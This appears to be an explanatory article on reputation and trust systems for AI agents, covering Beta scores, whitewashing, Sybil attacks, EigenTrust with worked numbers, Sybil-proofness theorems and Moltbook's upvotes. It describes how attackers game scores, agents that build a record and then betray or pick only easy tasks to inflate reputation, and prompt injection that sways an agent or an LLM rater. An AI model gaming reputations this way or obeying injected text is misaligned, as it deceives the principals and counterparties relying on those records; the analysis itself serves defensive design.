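# Reputation and Trust Systems for Interacting AI Agents: Upvotes, Allow-lists, Block-lists and How They Are Gamed

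## What trust between software agents rests on

A reputation or trust system is a set of records and rules that one party uses to decide whether to deal with another it does not know. Online markets were using such systems for people well before Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) surveyed them. The two sides of a transaction rate each other, and later customers look at the total. AI agents now need something similar. An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that some companies' agents already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet, where no central authority governs both sides.

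An agent deciding whether to trust another can use three tools. A reputation score is a number, calculated from past ratings, votes or transactions, that is used to predict conduct. An allow-list names the identities a service admits, and the service refuses or limits all others. A block-list names the identities a service refuses, and the service admits the rest. All three are tied to an identity, meaning the name, key, account or address by which others know an agent. Many of their failures happen because new identities are so easy to create.

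Suppose a small publisher's agent must get a 60-page contract translated from Portuguese by the evening, for 40 dollars paid in advance. It searches a directory and finds a seller that neither it nor the publisher has dealt with. The seller's Agent Card, the machine-readable profile that agents publish under Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), lists legal translation among its skills. The listing alone is weak evidence that the seller can do the job, because Agent Cards are self-claims, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, and it is unclear who vouches for them.

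If the seller signs its offer, the publisher's agent can verify that the offer came from the holder of a particular private key and that nobody altered it on the way. A certificate can tie the key to a company's web domain. Neither shows whether the seller can translate Portuguese, but a reputation score is evidence of that if the earlier buyers existed, reported honestly and bought something similar.

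An entry on an allow-list means that a seller passed an admission test run by, say, a marketplace operator, and the entry is only as reliable as that test. Absence from the list is hard to interpret, since a good new seller would be absent too. An entry on a block-list means that somebody had a reason to refuse that identity, or a grudge against it. A seller missing from a block-list may be good, but it may also be a bad seller that nobody has reported yet or one that registered a new name this morning.

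### Technical and social trust

A signature supports technical trust, which is confidence in an agent's identity, integrity or permissions based on a check that a computer can run. A score supports social trust, which is an expectation about how an agent will behave, based on its record, what other parties say about it and its incentives. Allow-lists and block-lists involve both, because looking up a name is a technical check, but the decision to list it was often a judgement about conduct.

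Rasmussen and Jansson drew a similar distinction in computer security in 1996, separating "hard security", such as authentication and access control, from "soft security", by which they meant social control. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) uses their terms and explains why hard security cannot replace soft security. Hard security protects the owner of a resource against intruders, but a buyer needs protection from the resource itself, for instance from a provider that misdescribes its service.

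Jøsang also distinguishes *reliability trust* from *decision trust*. Reliability trust is the probability one party assigns to another doing something on which the first party's welfare depends. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on that other party in a given situation. In his example, a sensible person refuses to climb down an old rope from a third-floor window during a fire drill but climbs down it in a real fire, with the same opinion of the rope. Falcone and Castelfranchi, whom Jøsang quotes, add that the possible damage can be too great to accept however unlikely it is. A score alone therefore never settles whether to hire. The same seller might be good enough for a 40-dollar translation but not for custody of the publisher's bank account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly treats reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that the delegating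 party sets for the task.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared the protocols that companies and blockchain developers had proposed for agents, and they sort the grounds for trust into six:

- **Claim**: what an agent states about itself, such as its Agent Card.
- **Brief**: a signed credential, usually from a third party.
- **Proof**: cryptographic evidence, for example a signature, or an attestation from secure hardware about which code ran.
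- **Stake**: a deposit that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves.
- **Reputation**: feedback from those who have dealt with the agent.
- **Constraint**: a technical limit on what the agent can do, which makes some trust unnecessary.

Proof and the signature on a Brief provide technical trust. Reputation and Stake provide social trust, Reputation through an agent's record and Stake through incentives. A Claim provides neither until somebody checks it. Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and that a score should be used to help rank candidates but never to waive a safety check. Their comparison is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it is better evidence of the gaps in each model than of how well a combination would perform.

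Technical trust does not guarantee social trust. Hu and Rong write that "verifiable identity is not the same as trustworthiness", and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) makes the same point about the web's certificate system, which authenticates domains, not conduct. Jøsang gives an example from the early days of online banking. Banks told customers to look for the browser's padlock as a sign of a secure connection. Criminals then set up imitation bank sites to steal passwords, and the browser displayed the padlock there too. Stronger cryptography does not solve this problem, because an agent can correctly prove that it followed a harmful policy exactly.

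Social trust does not require a known owner either. Suppose a translation agent has served 300 satisfied buyers under one public key, with no hint of who runs it. A buyer has decent reason to expect a good translation. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argue that failures of accountability online usually come from disposable identities rather than anonymity. Someone banned for sending spam from a free email account can open another. The translation agent does need its key, because any record requires enough technical trust to tie the 300 reports to the same agent.

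### The simplest score

A common way to turn reports into a number is the Beta reputation estimate. If a seller has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, its score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. The seller's chance of doing a job well is unknown, so every value from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely at the start. Each report then shifts the probabilities, which follow a Beta distribution, and the formula gives the mean of that distribution. In effect, every agent begins with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one.

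A seller with eight good reports and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer scores 1/2, and a seller with one good report and four bad ones scores 2/7, or about 0.29. This last seller can raise its score to 0.5 without improving its work by *whitewashing*, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.

The operator can start newcomers lower by using Jøsang's more general version of the formula, (*r* + *Ca*) / (*r* + *s* + *C*), where *a* is the base rate, the score of an agent with no reports, and *C* is the weight of that starting assumption, normally 2. The result is a weighted average of the base rate and the agent's own share of good reports, so an agent gains from a new name whenever its share is below the base rate. Our bad seller has one good report in five, so a base rate of 0.2 would be just low enough to remove its incentive. But an honest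 newcomer would then need five flawless jobs to reach 0.75, instead of two. An agent with one good report in ten would still gain from a new name, and only a base rate of zero removes the incentive for every agent.

The plain Beta score also fails to distinguish a newcomer from an agent with fifty good reports and fifty bad, since both score 0.5. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which agents rate tools, data sources and each other. Cairn addresses the problem by publishing a confidence figure next to each score. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 with confidence zero, and Cairn leaves any agent with confidence below 0.3 out of the recommendations it gives users. It also pulls scores with little evidence behind them towards 0.5, so one report of the worst kind lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458.

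This helps against whitewashing, since a new name does not appear in the recommendations until somebody rates it. Honest newcomers are left out too. They have no record to be judged on and cannot build one without customers, which is called the *cold start* problem.

### What cheap names cost the honest

The conflict between deterring whitewashers and welcoming newcomers extends beyond the Beta formula. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models it as a repeated game. Many players meet repeatedly in random pairs and can cooperate with or cheat each other. Each plays for a limited time and can take a new name. Players also make mistakes with a small probability that never falls to zero.

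A good deal of cooperation can survive in this setting if newcomers "pay their dues", that is, if they accept poor treatment for a while from players with established reputations. If everyone treated newcomers well, a player could cheat, change its name and be treated well again. To deter this, the loss from starting over must be at least as large as the gain from cheating. Suppose a seller can gain 40 dollars by taking an advance payment and delivering nothing, and a seller without a record earns 5 dollars less per job than an established one. The lower earnings must then last at least eight jobs to cancel the gain from cheating. An honest newcomer also loses 40 dollars over those eight jobs.

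Friedman and Resnick prove that, under their assumptions, no equilibrium, even one that spares honest newcomers, sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. The small chance of mistakes matters because it rules out arrangements that work only if nobody ever makes one. Of their assumptions, random pairing fits a market of agents least well, since buyers there pick their sellers. I expect this to change the form of the dues more than their existence, because a newcomer that buyers can avoid will lose orders or have to accept low prices.

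Operators can charge an entry fee or require a deposit, which makes a new name expensive from the start, so other participants don't need to treat newcomers badly. Hu and Rong warn that large deposits favour rich participants, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that having to build up a reputation favours incumbents. Ford and Strauss instead propose names that are free but can't be replaced. At their "pseudonym parties", people meet in person and each gets exactly one online persona, but they can stay anonymous. Someone would have to enforce a similar rule for agents, which would tie each agent to a principal and carry its record over to any new agent that principal launches.

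### Many names at once

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many names at the same time, rather than one after another as a whitewasher does, to gain influence meant for many independent parties. The attack matters wherever identities have votes, as on Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents upvote each other's posts, or in ERC-8004, an open registry where anyone can rate an agent. Thirteen invented buyers with one good report each would raise our bad seller's score from 0.29 to 0.75.

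In the theoretical paper that named the attack, *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer can tell that two strangers on a network are different entities. In his model, some entities follow the rules and others may do anything. The network delivers every message to everyone, and nobody can flood it. Entities have no physical links to each other, so each knows the others only through their messages. They can use public-key cryptography, and an identity can be as simple as a fingerprint of a public key, which nobody else can forge. But cryptography cannot show that two keys have different owners. This negative result is stronger because the model's assumptions about the network favor the defenders.

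Without a trusted authority, two strangers can directly show that they are distinct only by doing together something that one of them could not do alone. An entity can test them by requiring them to reply within a short time, store a large amount of data, or solve a computing puzzle. Douceur proves four limits on what these tests can achieve.

1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the test has to admit a phone, the owner of a server a thousand times as powerful gets a thousand identities.
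2. Unless the tester examines all identities at the same moment, the number has no limit, because the attacker passes the test under one name, frees its machine and passes again under the next. Storage tests are a partial exception. A tester can go on asking for pieces of the stored data, at the price of tying up most of everybody's storage.
3. Vouching does not help much. Suppose that an entity accepts any stranger for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. Once attackers control *q* accepted identities, whether through numbers or through resources, these can vouch for as many invented ones as they like.
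4. Vouching also fails if the honest participants test at different times. An attacker with the weakest machine can then present a different identity to each group of *q* of them. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, that makes 100 identities.

A system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all of them test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers exceeds the number of attackers in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

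Many systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that looked decentralised but derived each node's name from its internet address, and so relied on the bodies that hand out addresses. A proposed privacy feature of the new address standard would have removed much of the network's protection against fake identities, without anyone changing the network itself. An explicit authority also takes work to run. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person that each applicant gets just one certificate, and has to find and revoke lost and stolen ones.

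The second qualification is that Douceur's result does not address whether creating false identities is profitable. If each identity costs five dollars and a better score brings in three, anyone can still attack, but only those who want to do damage for its own sake have a reason to. A designer who cannot prevent false identities can still try to make them unprofitable.

### How attackers game a score

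Hu and Rong list the classic weaknesses of reputation: Sybil attacks, ballot stuffing, collusion, defamation of competitors and whitewashing. They add "reputation milking", in which an actor behaves well until the stakes are high enough to defect. These can be grouped into five attacks by their effect on a score. The figures below use the plain Beta formula.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
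|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | Runs many identities that pass for independent parties | Supplies the false reports in the next two rows |
| Inflation | Raises its own score with ratings that reflect no honest experience | One good and four bad reports, plus 13 false good ones: 0.29 to 0.75 |
| Suppression | Lowers a rival's score in the same way | Eight good and two bad reports, plus six false bad ones: 0.75 to 0.50 |
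| Whitewashing | Drops a bad record and returns under a new name | One good and four bad reports, then a new identity: 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Betrayal | Builds a good record in order to cheat once on a large job | Twenty good reports, then one bad: 0.95 to 0.91 |

Betrayal is particularly difficult to handle because every report involved is true. The formula counts the theft of a fortune and a late translation equally, as one bad report each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a milder, related tactic in which an agent inflates its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Scoring each kind of work separately helps with both problems, as does weighting each report by the money involved, but neither measure stops an agent that plans to leave after the theft.

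Chard and colleagues simulated several of these attacks on Cairn's scoring rule, with 100 random runs for each setting. Agents that slandered every peer did almost no harm until they approached half of the population, when the system began to flag nearly all honest agents as bad. Colluding groups, which praised their own members and gave everyone else zero, escaped detection once they were the majority. Agents that answered correctly for a time and then always wrongly were caught in 95 per cent of cases within the simulated period. These are stylised agents, and the designers were testing their own system. A more important limitation is that the simulation treats each rater as a separate party, and a Sybil attack breaks the assumption that honest raters are the majority.

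The most useful finding is that detection depended on how buyers chose their partners. When agents chose at random, or with a probability proportional to the score, the system identified persistent liars almost perfectly (F1, a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 1.00 and 0.94). When agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed threshold, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody hired the suspects any more and so nobody produced the reports needed to identify them. Cairn adds to the problem by halving the weight of evidence every three days so that scores follow changes in conduct. In the simulation, a flagged agent that received little work could therefore shed its bad reputation as a whitewasher does, but without changing its name. It drifted back into the pool, cheated again and had to be caught again.

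### What changes with language-model agents

Most of this theory predates language models. It still applies to agents built on them, but three properties of these agents make the attacks easier or the records less informative.

Software agents are easy to copy. One principal can run a thousand instances of an agent, and each can write its own plausible review, which once took a person some effort. Copies can also distort reputation scores when nobody intends it. The Beta formula counts ten reports as ten separate pieces of evidence, but ten agents on the same underlying model will tend to make the same misjudgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent reviewers.

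In a *prompt injection*, somebody places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Hu and Rong point out that this can make an agent with a good reputation depart from its usual conduct in the middle of a job, even though its record accurately describes its behaviour on other inputs. Prompt injection can also distort the ratings themselves. Cairn's automatic ratings come from a small language model that reads an excerpt of each result, and Chard and colleagues acknowledge that short embedded phrases can sway such models. They counter this with a rule that any text containing orders to the agent gets the lowest rating, zero. If the rule fails, a seller can inflate its score through the ratings of honest buyers, without creating false identities.

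Finally, an agent can change while keeping its name. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that the classical systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address the replacement of an agent's code. If an agent has 80 good reports and 20 bad ones, for a score of 0.79, and its principal switches it to a cheaper model that fails every time, its score is still 0.72 after ten failures. Gradually forgetting old reports corrects the score faster, but it discards useful evidence about unchanged agents at the same rate.

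Zhang and colleagues propose binding the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity together in a way that others can verify, so that they can see when the agent has been replaced. This is again technical trust, because it shows that the code is different but not whether it is worse. Hu and Rong advise treating every major update as a probationary period with closer scrutiny. The advice seems sound, but each time an honest principal installs a better model, it would again face the newcomer's dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

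## EigenTrust: one score from everyone's ratings in a file-sharing network

The Beta formula counts every report equally, whoever made it, so thirteen invented buyers can rescue a bad seller's score. An obvious improvement is to give more weight to reports from participants with good reputations. But the calculation then becomes circular, because every score depends on other scores. In 2003, three computer scientists at Stanford published EigenTrust, a way to solve this problem.

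Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust to stop the spread of fake files in peer-to-peer networks such as Gnutella, where people's computers (the peers) send files directly to each other and anyone can join under any username. Malicious peers answered almost every search with a decoy, a file that did not work or that someone had tampered with. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* argues that identifying malicious peers is better than identifying bad files, since an attacker can produce any number of files. *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing*, by Walsh and Sirer, describes a system called Credence that takes the opposite approach and has peers endorse files. Walsh and Sirer deployed Credence on the real Gnutella network, while the original evidence for EigenTrust comes from simulations.

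### How the calculation works

Each peer starts with its own downloads. Peer *i* counts its satisfactory downloads from peer *j* and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives the local rating *s*ᵢⱼ. It then sets negative ratings to zero and divides each rating by the total:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0).

If a peer's local ratings are nine for one supplier and one for another, it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. This step, called normalisation, gives every peer one unit of trust to hand out, so a malicious peer gains nothing by claiming a million good downloads from its accomplice. Slander also does little harm, because a peer can withhold its own trust from a rival but cannot subtract any.

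Normalisation also discards information. A known cheat and a stranger both get zero. Because the shares are relative, a peer that gives two suppliers 0.5 each may have had equally excellent or equally mediocre service from both.

Next, each peer asks the peers it trusts for their ratings, and weights the answers by how much it trusts them. Peer *i*'s opinion of a third peer *k* becomes the sum, over all peers *j*, of *c*ᵢⱼ × *c*ⱼₖ. Peer *i* can then ask the peers that those peers trust, and so on. Kamvar and colleagues assume that peers which supply good files also report honestly, and an attacker can exploit this.

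If *C* is the table of all the *c*ᵢⱼ, each further round of asking multiplies a peer's list of scores by *C*ᵀ, which is *C* with its rows and columns swapped. Under mild conditions on the network, all peers arrive at the same list after enough rounds. Multiplying that list by *C*ᵀ again leaves it unchanged, which makes it an eigenvector of *C*ᵀ and gives the algorithm its name.

The basic version fails when malicious peers rate only each other, because trust that reaches them never leaves. EigenTrust therefore relies on a few *pre-trusted* peers, for example the network's designers and first users. The full rule is

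*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*.

Here *t* is the list of scores, which add up to 1. The list *p* gives the pre-trusted peers shares that add up to 1 and gives everyone else zero, and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. In each round, each peer passes on a share 1 − *a* of its trust according to its ratings, and the remaining share *a* goes back to the pre-trusted peers. A peer that has rated nobody positively passes all its trust to the pre-trusted peers. The computation starts from *p* and repeats this rule until the scores stop changing noticeably.

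A peer's score can also be understood as the share of time a visitor would spend there in the long run while walking from peer to peer. At each step, the visitor jumps back to a pre-trusted peer with probability *a* and otherwise chooses the next peer according to the current peer's ratings. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, uses the same idea.

EigenTrust needs no central server. Since a peer could lie about its own score, the secure version has several other peers compute it and resolves disagreements by majority vote. A hash function picks these peers by mapping the scored peer's identifier to effectively random locations in the network, so an attacker cannot choose to compute its own score. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

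### An attacker with one fake friend

Suppose A is the only pre-trusted peer and gives all its trust to B. B gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to S1, an attacker that has sent B a few good files. S1 rates nobody, so its trust defaults to A. With *a* = 0.2, the scores change as follows.

| Round | A | B | S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.160 | 0.064 |
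| 3 | 0.366 | 0.621 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.657 | 0.293 | 0.050 |
| Settled | 0.536 | 0.429 | 0.034 |

In round 1, A passes 0.8 to B, and the other 0.2 returns to A through *p*. In round 2, B passes on 80 per cent of its 0.8, which is 0.64, and a tenth of that, 0.064, goes to S1. With so few peers, the scores swing back and forth for about twenty rounds before they settle to three decimal places.

Now S1 invents a second peer, S2, and the two rate only each other. S1's score rises from 0.034 to 0.084 and S2 gets 0.067, for a total of 0.151. B's rating of S1 has not changed, and neither fake rating reflects a real file. The pair gains because trust that S1 used to pass back to A now circulates between S1 and S2. Once the scores settle, the pair receives about 0.030 from B each round and returns a fifth of its total to A, so the total stops growing when these amounts are equal.

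Inventing more peers would not raise that total, because the inflow from B and the outflow to A would stay the same. A thousand fakes that rate only each other would also hold 0.151 between them. This is an advantage over the Beta score, which an attacker can push as close to 1 as they like with enough false reports. If B gave S1 nothing, the whole group would score zero.

The protection depends on *a*. With *a* = 0, no trust returns to A, and every two rounds a tenth of what A and B still hold passes to the attackers. In the end S1 and S2 hold all the trust, although they swap it every round, so their individual scores never settle. With *a* = 0.1 they hold 0.299 between them, and with *a* = 0.5 only 0.032. But a higher *a* also reduces the influence of everyone else's experience, and at *a* = 1 the scores just repeat the list of pre-trusted peers.

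### The simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of a Gnutella-like network. Most simulations had about 60 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. They made the conditions fairly hard. Malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers when they joined, so they received many requests, and good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5 per cent of the time.

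How peers use the scores affects how evenly the work is spread. In a test with 20 good peers and no attackers, always downloading from the highest-scoring peer gave one peer almost all the requests it could answer. Choosing peers with a probability proportional to their scores spread the work much more evenly, with the busiest peer serving 8 per cent of requests. Bad downloads were equally rare under both rules, so the other experiments used the probability-based rule.

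A new peer has a score of zero, so peers gain nothing by whitewashing. To give honest newcomers a chance, the simulated peers chose a supplier with a zero score 10 per cent of the time. The paper discusses six attacks and simulates the first four.

| Attack | What the malicious peers do | Effect with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Upload only fakes and do not know each other in advance | About 10% of downloads are bad |
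| Collective | Upload only fakes and rate each other in a ring | About 10% are bad with 40% malicious peers, against 87% without EigenTrust |
| Camouflage | Form a ring but upload some good files | Up to 28% are bad, when half of their uploads are good |
| Spies | Some upload only good files and pass their trust to others that upload fakes | About 400 good uploads buy 5,000 bad downloads |
| Sybil attack | One party runs thousands of peers and replaces each after one fake | It can take over the 10% reserved for newcomers |
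| Rare virus | A peer sends one infected file per hundred | EigenTrust does not address it |

Much of the remaining 10 per cent in the first two rows comes from the good peers' own mistakes. As the worked example suggests, the attackers gained almost nothing by forming a ring, because few good peers gave its members any trust to circulate.

Camouflage worked better because it gave the ring some initial trust. In that experiment, 20 of the 73 peers were malicious. Their best strategy was to send good files half the time, although this meant helping the network they wanted to disrupt.

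When some attackers specialised as spies, the group needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 with camouflage. Spies never send a bad file, so they can't be identified from their own record. EigenTrust relies on peers who supply good files also rating others honestly, but spies don't. This assumption is also doubtful for AI agents, even without malice, because an agent that translates well may be a poor judge of other translators.

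The paper's claim that EigenTrust works with up to 70 per cent malicious peers comes from simulations that assume the network computes the scores correctly. A majority vote is supposed to guarantee this, but Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group of more than 40 per cent of peers could influence the vote. They think so large a group is unlikely unless one party creates it through a Sybil attack. Douceur's result shows that no test among strangers can reliably rule out such an attack.

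The EigenTrust paper suggests making it harder to join, for example by requiring each new user to solve a puzzle that people can solve and computers cannot. In a network of AI agents, such a puzzle would exclude honest participants as well as fakes, but a fee or deposit could still work. Without one, the Sybil attack also harms honest newcomers, because the fakes so outnumber them that they are almost never chosen for the tenth of downloads reserved for peers with zero trust.

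Occasionally sending a virus among good files is a form of betrayal. A peer that has sent 99 good files and one infected one still has an excellent local rating of 98. Kamvar and colleagues considered this tolerable because people then used these networks mostly to trade music and films, not programs. It would be much less tolerable for agents that handle payments.

### The short allow-list behind the score

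EigenTrust looks democratic, as everyone's ratings enter the calculation. But all trust originates with the pre-trusted peers. Solving the rule for *t* gives

*t* = *a*[*p* + (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*p* + (1 − *a*)²(*C*ᵀ)²*p* + …].

The first term is the trust that the pre-trusted peers receive directly, the second is the trust they pass on, the third is what those recipients pass on, and so on, with a discount at each step. If no chain of positive ratings leads from a pre-trusted peer to a given peer, that peer's score is zero, even if a thousand other peers rate it highly.

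The pre-trusted peers are therefore a small allow-list, and the score depends on it. This list determines whose judgement counts at the start, not directly who may take part, as an ordinary allow-list does. Somebody has to choose the peers on it by means other than the score.

A mistake in the list can give attackers most of the trust in the network. If the operator of the four-peer network had pre-trusted S1 as well as A, with half of *p* each, the attackers' pair would hold 0.575 of all trust, nearly four times as much as before. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few, but leave the method of choosing to later research. In their basic design, only the pre-trusted peers need to know that they are on the list, which gives some protection against bribery or theft of their keys. Their scores reveal little about who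 they are, because pre-trusted peers scored above average in the simulations but rarely highest.

Marcianò, in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, criticises EigenTrust for flattening the scores of honest agents, and proposes a list of "pre-untrusted" agents, in effect a block-list. His method flags two agents as colluders if they give each other high and similar ratings while the rest of the community gives them low ones. He demonstrates it on one invented community of twelve agents, with thresholds set to suit the example, so it is unclear how well it would work elsewhere.

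In the four-peer network, A and B also rate each other highly, at 1 and 0.9, and nobody else rates them once S1 and S2 have paired up. If ratings within 0.1 of each other count as "similar", the test would flag this honest pair as readily as the fake one. It would also miss the ring in Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, where each malicious peer rates only the next, so no two rate each other.

### Why a symmetric score cannot be Sybil-proof

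A and B are hard to tell from S1 and S2 by their ratings alone, and this problem is general. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are, so renaming the participants would not change their scores. PageRank in its usual form is symmetric because its visitor restarts at a page chosen uniformly at random.

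*Sybil-proof* can mean two things. A function is value-Sybil-proof if an attacker cannot use invented identities to get any of its identities a higher score than it started with. It is rank-Sybil-proof if the attacker cannot use them to overtake or tie with someone who was ahead of it.

The theorem holds because an attacker can copy the whole network, inventing an identity for each participant and a fake rating for each real rating. Suppose an honest participant W scores higher than the attacker. The copy includes a fake W, whose position among the fakes is the same as W's position among the real participants, so a symmetric function has to give both the same score. The attacker now controls an identity that scores as high as W, without having done any work for anyone. The only symmetric functions that avoid this give everyone the same score, which makes them useless.

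An attacker often needs much less than a full copy. *Incentives in online systems II*, lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger theorem that no symmetric function is rank-Sybil-proof, even if attackers can add only one extra identity each. Making new identities somewhat expensive therefore does not restore the guarantee, although it may make an attack unprofitable. The slides draw on *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, a textbook chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011).

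The theorem does not apply to EigenTrust, because EigenTrust's list of pre-trusted peers singles out particular participants and so makes it asymmetric. A copy of the network would contain a fake A, but the fake A would not be on the list, so the copy would get no trust from the list.

EigenTrust is still not Sybil-proof. S1 more than doubled its score by adding S2, so the algorithm is not value-Sybil-proof. It is not rank-Sybil-proof either. Suppose B gives 0.75 to A, 0.15 to an honest newcomer C that rates nobody, and 0.10 to S1. C's score is then one and a half times S1's. After S1 adds S2, S1's score is almost twice C's, although B still rates C higher.

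### Scores from one participant's viewpoint

Another way to break the symmetry is to let each participant calculate its own scores, starting from the agents it has dealt with. An agent then has a separate reputation with each participant. A copied network does not help the attacker, because the participant calculating the scores has never dealt with anyone in the copy. Trust can reach the fakes only through ratings that real participants gave to the attacker, and a suitable formula can limit how much gets through.

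One such formula calculates the maximum flow of trust from the viewer to an agent, treating each rating as a pipe of limited width. According to Loiseau's slides, it is value-Sybil-proof, meaning that an attacker cannot raise its own score with fake identities. It is not rank-Sybil-proof, because the attacker can push a rival down the ranking by withdrawing ratings that carried trust to that rival. PathRank, which considers only the best single chain of ratings from the viewer, has both properties. A fake identity that the viewer can reach only through the attacker is always further away than the attacker.

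Personal scores move the cold-start problem from the agent being judged to the agent judging it. A buyer that has never dealt with anybody has no ratings, so every seller scores zero. It could use the scores of a participant it trusts. EigenTrust does this for the whole network by computing global scores from the viewpoint of the pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues also let a peer mix the global score with its own ratings, so that it can avoid a supplier that cheats only this peer and treats everyone else well.

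### Many fakes with modest scores

A rule can prevent any one score from being inflated and still allow a profitable attack. Suppose an attacker has done ten hours of real work for a viewer and then invents a thousand workers who claim to have worked for the attacker. Under maximum flow, each invented worker can score up to ten, the same as the attacker. If the viewer does work for those with good reputations, the attacker can collect that work a thousand times instead of once.

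Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore add up the reputation of all the attacker's identities. They study networks in which agents voluntarily do measurable work for each other and each agent scores the others from its own viewpoint. They compare the attacker's total with the reputation it would have earned by its real work alone, which they find by merging all its identities into one. An attack is *strongly beneficial* if the total is positive when the reputation from real work is zero, or if the ratio of the total to the reputation from real work grows without limit as the attacker adds identities.

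Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that such attacks are unavoidable under three plausible assumptions. Stannat and colleagues object that this proof ignored the real work the attacker did to get started, and that it fails once this work is counted. They repair the proof by also assuming that adding more fakes next to each other never lowers the scores of the earlier ones. Maximum-flow scores satisfy this assumption, so they are vulnerable.

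They then turn the assumption round and prove that no attack is strongly beneficial in terms of reputation if a scoring rule meets five conditions:

1. An agent has a positive score only if a chain of work connects it to the viewer.
2. If several chains lead to an agent, its score is at most the sum of what separate agents at the end of each chain would get.
3. In a line of fakes where each vouches for the next, the total score stays finite however long the line grows.
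4. Fakes attached side by side to the attacker have no more reputation in total than a single one would have.
5. Trust passed along a chain never exceeds its weakest link, and with several chains these limits add up.

The proof also uses a condition that the theorem does not list, which is that the second fake in a line scores no higher than the first would alone. In the example, the fourth condition would limit the thousand invented workers to a total score of ten, however many more the attacker added.

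The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests. The ratio of what an attacker gains to what it contributes must be finite, but it can be large, so an attacker might still get back ten times the reputation it earned. Stannat and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that it prevents anyone from taking unlimited work from the network without contributing unlimited work.

The theorem also concerns reputation, and it carries over to work only if limiting the reputation an attacker can gain also limits the work it can extract. This is not true of personalised PageRank, the version of PageRank that always restarts at the viewer. Its scores cannot exceed 1, but Stannat and colleagues report an earlier finding that an attacker can extract unlimited work with one fake identity and two very large fake ratings between itself and that identity. S1 and S2 have the same structure. Their score of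 0.151 is bounded, but while they keep it, peers will continue to choose them for about 15 per cent of downloads whenever all four peers offer the file.

The fourth condition disadvantages honest agents. If ten real translators have each worked only for the same client, a viewer who knows only that client cannot distinguish them from ten fakes, so the ten translators must share the reputation that one would have had alone. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the incentive to cooperate, but they do not test how much cooperation remains. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse call their scheme Sybil-tolerant, a more modest claim than Sybil-proof.

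## Upvotes on a social network of AI agents: Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, uses a much simpler rule than EigenTrust, taken from Reddit. Agents vote posts and comments up or down, and every vote counts equally, with no equivalent of EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. This rule is symmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense, so it cannot be Sybil-proof. It also lacks EigenTrust's limit on what a group of fake accounts can gain, because each additional account adds a full vote.

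### How agents join and vote

Agents on Moltbook typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that works continuously on its owner's computer. OpenClaw gets instructions for new tasks from text files called "skills", and Moltbook is one of these skills. Attackers have used the same format for malicious add-ons. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes what happens when an owner installs the Moltbook skill. The agent registers with a single request to the site, without proving who it is. The owner then claims the agent by email and by publishing a post on X.

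The skill file also includes an instruction for the agent to schedule a recurring task. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It looks at the feed, may comment on a post or write one, and then stops until the next round. The site's operator can edit this checklist and, within the hour, change what tens of thousands of agents do.

On Moltbook, a post's score comes from its upvotes and downvotes. The feed can list posts by score, so early votes affect which posts later agents read. The same votes also affect each agent's reputation score, called *karma*, a running total that grows with the approval its contributions receive.

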